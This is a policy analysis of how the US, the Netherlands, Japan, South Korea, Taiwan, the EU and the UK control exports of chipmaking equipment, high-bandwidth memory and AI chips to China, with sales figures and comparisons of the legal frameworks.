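The Dutch and Japanese governments may be stricter towards some buyers than their published rules suggest. In March 2025 CSIS found that no ally had restricted particular Chinese chip companies as the United States had, "at least not publicly". In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that both countries had imposed some such restrictions on specified tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron. The report is based on data from the five largest equipment makers and argues for much tighter controls.

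Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a government that controls servicing can limit what a factory does with equipment it already has. According to CSIS, the Dutch government allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply parts for them. The congressional committee found that ASML was still selling maintenance in China and had a repair centre in Beijing. ASML had also applied for US licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn, and to its own repair subsidiaries, but BIS had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. The lack of US approval did not necessarily stop the work, because most of ASML's shipments from the Netherlands don't need it.

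### Sales to China before and after the controls

Chinese companies bought heavily before the allied rules took effect. Japan's controls began more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls began almost eleven months after. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, which gave Chinese buyers several months' warning. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose about 70 per cent, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS.

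Sales to China stayed high after the rules took effect. The five largest equipment makers earned $38 billion in China in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of their total revenue rose from about 25 to 39 per cent. It reached 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron and 36 per cent at both ASML and the American company Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). ASML's sales in China were a little over $10 billion in 2024 (heise online's *Lithography systems*).

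The committee also calculated how many of ASML's lithography machines went to China, as a percentage of the number sold:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26 | 45 | 70 |
| Dry DUV | 36 | 52 | 64 |
| All lithography | 29 | 44 | 59 |

These percentages overstate China's importance to ASML's revenue, because the EUV machines sold elsewhere cost far more. They can also rise when customers in other countries buy less. But the rising share of immersion machines and the near tripling of NXT:1980i orders suggest that Chinese companies switched to the best model still available. For most of 2024, only the narrow US restriction applied to that model, so factories that officially made less advanced chips could buy it freely.

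The timing of the 2023 surge fits a rush to beat the deadlines, but the import figures do not separate controlled machines from uncontrolled ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the total increase was stockpiling. China was also building many factories for ordinary chips, which the controls deliberately did not cover, and some deliveries would have filled orders placed before the rules.

China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 24 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, close to the company's full-year forecast of just over 25 per cent of system sales. Chinese factories may simply have needed less equipment after two years of heavy buying.

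The allied rules seem to have slowed China's most advanced chip production, despite their late start and the high sales of machines to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only slowly, while its share of the market for older chips was rising. Chinese companies had not produced a commercially viable DUV scanner either, although one had reportedly built a prototype that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing. However, the stockpiled machines will remain useful for years, and controls on new sales do not remove them.

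### The American complaint of unequal treatment

American companies argue that they lose sales to competitors subject to looser rules. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, predicted this in testimony to the Senate in February 2023, before the allies had published their controls. He said the agreement would leave out three American measures: limits on the work citizens may do, restrictions on listed buyers, and controls on supplies for China's own equipment makers. Japanese and Dutch companies would therefore be able to export goods and services that their American competitors could not.

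The committee's figures support part of this prediction. They cover sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list at the time, including lists that do not themselves require an export licence. The three American manufacturers' combined sales to these companies fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs over the same period, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

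The complaint is more convincing for Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so its scanner sales to restricted buyers don't take orders from American companies. The objection to those sales is mainly about security.

American companies also kept much of their Chinese business by selling to companies that the United States had not yet listed. In 2024, two American manufacturers earned 20 per cent of their combined revenue from companies that were on a restricted list by February 2025, whether or not those companies were listed at the time of sale. The figure for ASML and Tokyo Electron was 19 per cent. Lam Research's sales to this group rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its sales to companies already listed fell.

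American licence requirements did not always prevent sales, either. One manufacturer submitted 196 applications between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC and its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The committee thought the approved exports were very unlikely to include advanced equipment, but the figures still weaken the claim that American companies faced a complete ban while their competitors sold freely.

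The Dutch government has defended its narrower rules by saying that it controls equipment whose uncontrolled export would threaten public security, and that its officials need to examine the buyer and intended use in each case. This gives it little basis for refusing a sale simply because an American company would not be allowed to make the same sale. The Netherlands had also given up sales of its most advanced machine to China well before the United States imposed comparable limits on its own manufacturers.

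Japan has gone further towards accepting the argument for equal conditions, at least in principle. Its trade ministry said it revised its thresholds in 2024 to ensure a level playing field. But Japan did not copy every American restriction, and equal conditions could also mean relaxing a Japanese rule that is stricter than its foreign equivalent.

The two sides also disagree about how much tighter rules would cost. Nishimura said in 2023 that Japan's controls would have only a limited effect on its companies' earnings, but those controls did not restrict most sales to China. The committee argues that toolmakers could afford even much broader restrictions, because chipmakers would build the same factories elsewhere. It quotes ASML's former chief executive Peter Wennink, who said that excluding China from growth might cause a "temporary hiccup" but would not much change the company's outlook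 for 2030. A company could still lose revenue for several years before the new factories opened, and Tokyo Electron is particularly exposed because it makes a large share of its sales in China.

The committee wants the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls fully, including those on the older immersion scanners. It recommends applying the foreign direct product rule to their companies, which are currently exempt, if they refuse. The MATCH Act, a bill pending in Congress, also calls for alignment.

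## South Korea, Taiwan and the December 2024 rules

South Korea and Taiwan were not part of the January 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines, although they make most of the world's advanced memory and processors. On 2 December 2024 the United States claimed jurisdiction over some of their exports to China, using the same kind of rule it had used against Russia. The new rule also exempted partner countries, but this time South Korea and Taiwan were not among them.

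BIS issued two rules that day. One added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The other, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), created a control on high-bandwidth memory and two foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. It also introduced controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). Exporters had until 31 December 2024 to comply with most of the second rule.

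### The two equipment rules

BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying machines from outside the United States that depended on US technology. Its first new rule covers a limited set of advanced tools going to any buyer in China. The second covers a much wider range of tools, but only if the deal involves one of 16 organisations that BIS has marked on the Entity List for their role in advanced chip production.

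Under both rules, a single chip made with American tools can bring a foreign machine under US jurisdiction. BIS concluded that such tools are so common in chip factories that exporters should treat any chip in a listed machine as a warning sign that the rules apply.

BIS does not automatically refuse applications to supply the 16 organisations. Unless an organisation's entry on the list sets a different policy, officials review an application case by case if a foreign competitor could supply a machine with the same function without a US licence. Refusing such an application might only mean that the competitor makes the sale instead.

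### Who was exempt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted 33 countries from most of the new equipment requirements: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the UK and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. All 33 were already on the list of countries exempt from the Russia rules. The new list omits five economies that are on the Russia list: Cyprus, Liechtenstein, Malta, South Korea and Taiwan. The copy of the new list on the BIS website, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, shows no amendment since December 2024.

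| | Russia rules | December 2024 equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Economies on the list | 32 at first, later 38 | 33 |
| Reason for exemption | Commitment to substantially similar controls | Membership of export control groups and legal power to control the equipment |
| South Korea | Exempt since March 2022 | Not on the list |
| Taiwan | Exempt since February 2023 | Not on the list |
| Exporter's ownership | Irrelevant | Companies with a Chinese parent can still need a US licence |

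BIS justified the new exemption by pointing out that the governments belonged to groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and had the authority to control the most important equipment. A country could therefore qualify before it had used that authority.

South Korea was left out even though it belongs to all four of the main export control groups. According to CSIS, US officials had decided that South Korea lacked equivalent controls. Taiwan is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

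A country that is not on the list can still exempt its exporters from the US licence requirement in the first equipment rule by adopting equivalent controls on the tools in question. South Korea could therefore regain control over these sales by restricting them itself. The United States offered it the same incentive in 2022.

Suppose a Dutch company and a South Korean company make the same advanced deposition machine, which contains an ordinary controller chip. Both want to sell it to a chip factory in Shanghai. The Dutch company needs whatever licence the Netherlands requires, but not an American one. The South Korean company needs a US licence unless its own government has an equivalent control. If the Dutch company belonged to a Chinese group, it would need a US licence too, even though it ships from an exempt country.

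The second equipment rule restricts South Korea less than Taiwan. South Korea is in a group of close US partners. Exporters in that group need a licence to supply the 16 organisations only for one class of equipment, and only if their government has no equivalent control. Taiwan is outside the group, so the requirement covers a much wider range of machines made by Taiwanese companies.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

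BIS noted that Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported high-bandwidth memory. Restricting this memory could therefore limit China's output of AI chips even if Chinese factories learned to make the processors.

The rule defines the controlled product by its memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes transferred per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A high-bandwidth memory stack needs a licence for China if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. For example, a stack that transfers 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 7.3. Every stack in production in December 2024 was above the limit. BIS chose density because a limit on total bandwidth would have let chip designers use a larger number of smaller stacks.

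Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korea's two big memory manufacturers. The October 2022 foreign direct product rule for advanced computing extends the control to the memory stacks they make in South Korea. The list of 33 exempt countries covers only equipment, so adding South Korea to it would not exempt the two companies' memory sales. CSIS nevertheless thought that Washington might later exempt South Korean memory if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

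Applications to sell the memory to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial, while those to supply foreign-owned companies in China have a presumption of approval. Samsung and SK Hynix lost Chinese customers because of the control but kept their main role in the AI supply chain, since they can still send memory to Taiwan for use in Nvidia's chips.

The control applies to memory shipped as a separate product. Once a manufacturer has packaged it with a processor, whether the finished chip needs a licence depends on the rules for the processor. BIS created an exception for less advanced memory, with a density below 3.3, so that companies from the United States and its close partners could keep using packaging plants in China.

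The exception comes with checks to prevent diversion. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging plant. A plant that does not belong to a company from the United States or a partner country must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks inside. An unexplained discrepancy of more than 1 per cent must be reported to BIS within 60 days.

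The same rule made it harder for Chinese factories to develop their own high-bandwidth memory. Under the 18-nanometre limit for DRAM set in October 2022, a factory could still increase the memory's capacity by redesigning the memory cells or stacking them. BIS replaced that limit with one covering DRAM that has a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. This part of the rule may benefit Samsung and SK Hynix, since it restricts potential competitors.

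### Samsung and SK Hynix's factories in China

The two companies also buy American chipmaking tools, including for their factories in China. Samsung makes NAND flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. In 2020 and 2021 they invested more than $20 billion to buy or build facilities in Dalian and Xi'an, according to CSIS.

The October 2022 controls could have cut these factories off from new American equipment. The United States avoided this by giving them validated end-user status, a standing authorisation for a named site to receive specified US goods without a licence for each shipment. It withdrew that status in 2025. *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026) reports that the companies have needed annual permission to bring in equipment since the start of 2026. As of 9 December 2026, they were still waiting for permission for 2027.

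Annual permission makes it harder to plan a factory whose equipment may take years to pay for itself. An industry expert quoted by 권 said the Chinese plants do not make the companies' most advanced products, but they make many chips and need regular upgrades to keep costs down. The United States can therefore put pressure on the plants without closing them.

A dispute over the Dalian plant shows how this pressure can conflict with other US aims. SK Hynix wanted to expand production there and use the income to help pay for new memory factories in New York, but US officials held up the equipment licences, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The New York investment could have been worth $45 billion. On 4 December 2026 Reuters reported that SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm had dropped the plan. Solidigm said only that it was considering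 options and had not chosen one. The title of Lee's opinion article, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026), sums up the case for treating the company more generously.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Taiwan's main difficulty has been finding out who will use the chips it makes. TSMC manufactures more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly to other companies' designs. It made Huawei's first Ascend 910 AI processor in 2019, but stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 to comply with the US foreign direct product rule. Huawei's revenue fell by 23 per cent between 2019 and 2021, and CSIS attributes much of the damage to the loss of TSMC.

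In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910B, and found components made by TSMC. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had reportedly ordered them from TSMC, but it denied doing business with Huawei. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation.

TSMC could refuse an order from Huawei, but an order from an unlisted designer looked like ordinary business. However, a foundry sees the designs it manufactures, so it can check whether a chip looks like an AI processor, whoever ordered it.

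In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set out new checks for foundries and chip packaging companies. A foundry must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise in one of several accepted ways, such as having an approved packaging company confirm that the chip is below the limits.

The United States narrowed these routes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is due to take effect on 19 November 2026. The change affects designers in places where the most advanced AI chips can be exported only with a licence. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, it is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 warns that Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies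 could also suffer, because they used the approved-packager route to process foreign orders quickly.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan already had some stricter restrictions on China than other US partners did. CSIS describes Taiwan as a partial exception to the general pattern that allies have no controls on advanced chips for China as a whole. Taiwan also has laws, separate from its export controls, that limit what its citizens and companies may do for the Chinese chip industry.

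In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to supply them. *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (Lin and Liu, 2025) describes Taiwan's export controls as moving closer to US policy.

The Taiwanese and American lists still differ. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Taiwanese researcher recommended reviewing organisations that the United States had listed before 2022, but opposed copying every American listing automatically. Case-by-case review would leave the decisions with Taipei, but Taiwan would have to investigate each company itself.

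Taiwan has also considered controls based on the chip rather than the buyer. In June 2026 its government was studying restrictions on AI chips above a certain level of computing power, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制* (2026). Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was not then a crime in Taiwan. The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made the island's stock market the fifth largest in the world.

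Taiwan's plans also include penalties. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* links the tougher approach to a tariff deal with the United States. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Taiwan's economy ministry was planning to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington. If it does, Taiwanese authorities could act under their own law against sales that currently break only American rules.

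### Why they moved faster on Russia

South Korea stayed out of the 2014 sanctions on Russia over Crimea but joined the 2022 coalition within days, and Taiwan's TSMC soon left the Russian market. Neither economy has moved as fast on China, mainly because both have far more to lose there.

In 2022 about 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China. That figure includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble their products there, so it overstates sales to Chinese brands. The United States overtook China as South Korea's largest export market in 2023, which may have made it easier to side with Washington. But Samsung and SK Hynix cannot easily move their Chinese factories, which depend on the goodwill of both the American and Chinese governments.

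South Korean officials also had reason to fear retaliation. After the December 2024 rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricted graphite, according to Holland & Knight (2024). A similar ban could hurt South Korea, which has a smaller economy and a large electronics industry.

South Korean law was another obstacle, at least until 2024. The Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to add goods to its control list only in line with the established international groups. This mattered less for the Russia controls, which relied heavily on those groups' existing lists, but the newest chipmaking tools were not on those lists. On 21 August 2024 South Korea amended the law to allow controls based on "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation". That wording could cover an agreement among a few countries, such as the one between the United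 States, Japan and the Netherlands.

By March 2025 South Korea had not used the new power to restrict advanced chip technology, and its list of restricted buyers included only those under UN Security Council sanctions. CSIS argues that gaps in allies' laws cannot fully explain their weaker controls, and that their willingness to act also matters.

South Korea restricts some technology transfers to China, but largely to protect its own companies. Businesses need government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies", and the government has repeatedly blocked transfers that could help Chinese competitors. In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees accused of trying to steal trade secrets for a Chinese chipmaker. These measures protect South Korea's lead in making chips, whereas the US memory control limits South Korean companies' chip sales to China.

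Taiwan also considers its defence. Its leaders have called the chip industry a "silicon shield" because an attack on the island would disrupt supplies that the whole world needs. Controls that keep advanced production in Taiwan fit this idea, but cutting off Chinese customers is harder to reconcile with it, because China would then have less to lose from a disruption.

The American rules may also have made it less urgent for the South Korean and Taiwanese governments to act. The United States already restricts many of the sales they would control, so they can let it take the blame from China. In exchange, they give up some control over their own companies' exports. Samsung and SK Hynix, for example, have had to wait for American permission to equip their factories in China.

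## The control lists of the EU and the UK

South Korea and Taiwan have so far left many of the restrictions on China to the United States. The EU and the UK have put advanced chips and chipmaking machines on their own control lists, including items that Russia has blocked from the Wassenaar list. Since 2024 these lists have moved closer to the American one. But European law still has no real equivalent of the US controls on particular buyers, on supplies to advanced chip factories or on goods made abroad.

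### What EU law leaves to member states

Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's export control law, is the common list of dual-use items for which exporters need a licence from their own member state. If another member state has recently refused essentially the same sale, the exporter's authorities must consult that state first, but they can still approve the export.

Three articles deal with items that are not on the common list:

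- Article 4 covers items that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.
- Article 9 allows a member state to control further items for reasons of public security or human rights.
- Article 10 allows a member state to apply an entry on another member state's national list.

Article 4 normally applies only if the authorities have warned the exporter or the exporter knows about the intended use. Sixteen member states have extended it to exporters that suspect such a use, though Belgium has done so only in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026). Germany, France and the Netherlands have not extended it.

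Nineteen of the 27 member states reported measures under Article 9 in the same notice, dated 8 May 2026. Some of these measures, including those of the Czech Republic, Estonia and Ireland, give the government the power to restrict unlisted items but do not name any.

Belgium reported no Article 9 controls. If a Belgian company wants to sell China a deposition machine that is on the Dutch list but not on the common one, the Belgian authorities can use the Dutch entry to require a licence. To do so, they must tell the company that the machine may be meant for a use that raises security concerns. Otherwise the company can normally export it without a licence, although a Dutch competitor would need one.

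### The patchwork of national lists

At least seven EU member states have adopted national lists covering emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* attributes these separate lists to Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar and warns that they may differ in language, legal form and coverage.

The Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment because the Netherlands has a large industry producing it. France and Italy adopted lists in 2024 that cover quantum and semiconductor technology. In July 2026 the Commission published a new compilation of the Spanish, Dutch and Finnish lists. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes Spain's list as ranging from chipmaking equipment and quantum computers to ammonium nitrate, and Finland's as covering high-performance chips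 and the computers that contain them.

Germany controls certain dry-etching machines and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the newest kind, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel. It also controls some electron microscopes that can photograph a chip's layers and software that reconstructs the circuit from the pictures. A competitor could use the microscopes and software together to copy a chip's design.

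Even where two countries control the same machine, they may exempt different destinations. The German controls on etching machines do not apply to exports to a group of close partners that includes the United States, the UK and Japan. The Dutch national controls apply to all destinations outside the EU unless an entry provides otherwise. Exporting an etching machine on both lists to Japan would therefore require a licence from the Netherlands but not from Germany, while exporting it to South Korea would require one from either country.

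### How the EU got around the Russian veto

The Commission can amend the common list through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. But Article 17 of the regulation ties amendments to commitments that member states have accepted in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. As long as Russia blocked new items there, the Commission had few to add to the list.

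On 23 May 2025, the member states informed the Commission that all of them had committed, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites these commitments as a reason for its changes to the list. The wording allowed the Commission to treat a promise among EU governments as a Wassenaar commitment, even though the Wassenaar Arrangement had not adopted the items. Neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the change, and the new list took effect on 15 November 2025.

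Most of the blocked items that the EU added concern electronics. They include lithography, etching and deposition equipment, photomasks for EUV machines, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The EU numbered the additions in a new "500" series to separate them from items agreed in the international groups.

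Governments also appear to have worked from a shared text, since their entry numbers are similar. Quantum computers are entry 4A506 on the EU list, 4A1906 on the German list and 4A906 on the American one. Although Russia could keep the entry off the Wassenaar list, the other members could still adopt nearly the same rule at home.

The change probably mattered most in countries such as Belgium and Poland, which had no Article 9 controls. Their authorities now had to license the same chipmaking equipment as other member states. Countries with national lists gained a common definition but could keep stricter entries.

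The EU made a second round of additions a year later through Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The additions cover equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, equipment for cleaning single wafers, and more items for EUV lithography, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) adds that the update includes some chips for advanced computing. The changes that Wassenaar members announced in December 2025 did not cover AI chips or chipmaking equipment, so these additions presumably came from the EU members' separate commitments.

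This method is slower than national action. The Netherlands controlled exports of its advanced immersion scanners in September 2023, more than two years before they appeared on the common list. The method also seems to require every member state to accept the commitment. If so, one EU government could keep an item off the common list, much as Russia can at Wassenaar, though the others could still act under Article 9.

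The Commission's power to amend the list was also temporary, lasting five years from 9 September 2021. The Commission used it seven times up to December 2025, six times to update the list and once to exclude Russia from the EU's general export authorisations. It argued for a further five years in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published that July.

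### The UK's national controls

Since leaving the EU, the UK has been able to change its list without waiting for other governments. On 1 April 2024 it introduced national controls on semiconductor and quantum technology, including quantum computers, cryogenic equipment and technology for gate-all-around transistors. The government combined these controls with open general licences for exports to close allies.

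The UK was due to adopt similar entries on 16 December 2025, a month after the EU's new list took effect. In *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025), Pillsbury expected the change to bring the two lists broadly into line. Neither side had a legal duty to follow the other.

Further British changes were due to take effect on 1 December 2026. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), some reflect changes agreed in 2025 by the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups. Others, on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, are part of the UK's "wider international commitments" on export controls, though the notice does not name the partners. As in the EU, the main chip-related additions seem to come from outside the formal Wassenaar process.

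The UK has also simplified its licences for exports to allies. One open licence for dual-use items now replaces a general authorisation inherited from EU law and a licence for exports to EU members. Companies already registered for the inherited authorisation can use it until 1 April 2027, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), a copy of the updated government notice. The change applies only in Great Britain. Northern Ireland remains under the EU's dual-use rules, so exporters there may need a different general licence.

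### The US exception for equivalent controls

The United States adopted many of the same controls on 6 September 2024. BIS required licences for quantum computers, technology for gate-all-around transistors and some equipment for chipmaking and 3D printing, even for exports to allies. It also created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries with equivalent controls.

A country qualifies separately for each item. BIS publishes a table of items and eligible destinations, and a country may be listed for quantum computers but not for 3D printers. The first countries to qualify for at least some items included Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and several EU members with national lists, among them France, Italy and Spain. Since November 2025 the common list has given the remaining EU members a stronger claim to inclusion, but BIS still decides whether to add them.

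An American company can use the exception to ship a cryogenic cooler for a quantum computer to a laboratory in an eligible country without a licence. If the laboratory's country is not eligible for that item, the company needs a licence or another exception. A government that adopts the controls therefore gives its laboratories and companies easier access to American technology.

The exemption from the Russia rules removed the need for a US licence when a partner country's companies sold to Russia, while the 2024 exception makes trade among the partners easier. In both cases each government writes its own law, and the US government offers a benefit to those whose laws it considers close enough to its own. Neither arrangement requires a treaty or gives any member a veto.

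This aligns lists quickly but does much less to align decisions, because two countries can control the same machine and still disagree about whether to allow its sale to a particular Chinese factory. Partners also have no formal say over the table, so BIS could change it without their consent. The exception does not cover the AI chips that the United States has restricted since October 2022, which have their own rules.

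### How the three sets of rules compare

As of early December 2026, the three sets of rules are most alike on design software and furthest apart on buyers and foreign-made goods.

| | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Licence for chips above set performance limits, for China and many other destinations | Some advanced computing chips on the common list; Finland also has national controls | Updated controls on advanced computing due from 1 December 2026 |
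| Chipmaking equipment | Listed machines, and almost any equipment for advanced Chinese factories | Listed machines, with extra national controls in some member states | Listed machines, with open licences for allies |
| Design software | Listed software, including some for gate-all-around chips | Listed software, including some for gate-all-around chips | Listed software, including some for gate-all-around chips |
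| Technology passed to people | Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export | No general equivalent; controls on sending technology abroad and on some technical assistance | No general equivalent; controls on sending technology abroad and on some assistance |
| Buyer list | Entity List | None in export control law; sanctions lists only | None comparable; sanctions lists only |
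| Goods made abroad | Covered if they meet the foreign direct product or de minimis rule | No equivalent | No equivalent |

The European lists have moved closer to the US controls on AI chips since early 2025. The EU's 2025 update added one entry for certain integrated circuits and another for computers that contain them, but the official summary gives no performance limits. The 2026 announcement is more specific and mentions chips with one or more digital processing units. Finland's list names graphics processors (GPUs) and tensor processors (TPUs), the two main types of AI chip.

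European factories make few leading AI chips, so these controls matter mainly for resale. They apply to goods leaving the EU, whatever their origin. A Finnish trader sending Nvidia processors to China may therefore need both Finnish and American licences. If the trader ignores the American rule, Finnish customs can still stop the shipment under Finnish law.

The American rules also take more account of how buyers use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule places new restrictions on exports to overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The European lists control the export of the chip itself, so a Chinese company that rents computing power in another country does not need an export licence for the chips it uses there.

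The EU and the UK list machines by their technical specifications. Neither has a general rule, as the US does, that covers unlisted equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory.

The rules on design software are more similar because Wassenaar members agreed in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to control programs for designing gate-all-around chips. The EU's 2025 update also added software that reconstructs a chip's layout from microscope images, a type of software that Germany controls.

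US law treats showing controlled technical drawings to a Chinese engineer in a company's Texas office as a "deemed export" to China, so the company may need a licence. The EU has no general rule of this kind. A company in Eindhoven could show the same drawings to a Chinese employee there without an export licence, but would need one to email them to Shanghai.

EU law restricts technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Seven member states (Belgium only in part) reported measures that extend these restrictions to assistance with unlisted items once the authorities have given a warning. Unlike the American control, these restrictions do not generally cover helping China make advanced chips.

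Europe has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so a factory in Malaysia that makes AI chips with a Dutch scanner does not need a Dutch export licence to sell the chips to China.

The EU also has no counterpart to the American 25 per cent threshold for components. It has a narrower rule to stop companies from hiding a controlled part inside an uncontrolled product. The product needs a licence if the part is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. To decide whether the part is the principal element, officials weigh its quantity, its value and the technical know-how involved. But the rule applies only to goods exported from the EU, so it does not give the EU control over a European component in a machine that another country exports.

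### Who should decide

National governments have practical reasons to keep control of licensing. They deal directly with their companies, hold most of the intelligence about suspicious buyers and can act quickly. The Dutch controls of 2023 would have come much later if the Netherlands had waited for the common list. Member states also point out that the EU treaties leave national security to them. A government that shares an intelligence assessment or gives up a major sale may not want the Commission or other member states to make the final decision.

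National decisions, however, create gaps between countries' rules and can leave one country exposed to foreign pressure. China can put pressure on the Netherlands over ASML without confronting the other 26 EU members. A common decision would spread that risk and make it harder for companies to benefit from weaker rules elsewhere in the EU.

The Commission's 2024 White Paper on Export Controls proposed uniform EU controls on items blocked in the international groups, a forum for political coordination with member states, better coordination of national lists and an early evaluation of the regulation. The 2025 update largely delivered the uniform controls. The Commission had planned to launch the evaluation in the first quarter of 2025, but the public consultation did not open until 23 July 2026. It closed on 15 October, according to the European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call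 for Evidence*.

These proposals would bring the lists together but leave licensing with national authorities. The EU would still have no equivalent of BIS to decide applications for the whole bloc or investigate companies in every member state, so two governments could still treat the same Chinese buyer differently.

Supporters of American leadership argue that the United States cannot wait for 27 EU governments to agree on controls on China. It already has detailed rules on chips, and its technology gives it influence over foreign companies. It can also close a gap by regulating those companies directly, as it did with some South Korean exports in December 2024.

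CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives several reasons why a mandate from Congress may work badly in Europe. It would bypass the consent of European voters and expose individual countries to Chinese retaliation. It could also interrupt the EU's slow progress towards a common policy. BIS has lost experienced negotiators, restricted travel to Wassenaar Arrangement meetings and reduced staff contacts with foreign governments, which weakens the claim that Washington is best placed to manage a joint system.

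The same paper goes too far in arguing that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls outside the Wassenaar list. Both did so in 2023, and the Dutch government expressly relied on Article 9. European governments can legally go further than Wassenaar on listed items, so the remaining differences there are partly a political choice. A European version of the foreign direct product rule would be a much larger step and would probably require new legislation.

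The EU has resisted American attempts to make that choice for it. On 30 November 2026 it told the US not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU warned against coercive measures against European equipment makers but said it shared the US security aim.

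## Rules on selling AI chips to allies and partners

US export controls also affect allies as customers, because their cloud companies and researchers buy AI chips from Nvidia and AMD. In January 2025 the United States announced a worldwide licensing system for these sales but never enforced it. In November 2026 it replaced most of that system with narrower rules, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries.

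### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training. Exceptions to the licence requirement divided the world into three groups:

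- Companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK, could generally receive chips in those places without a licence.
- Most other countries could import chips up to a cap.
- BIS would normally refuse applications for China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo.

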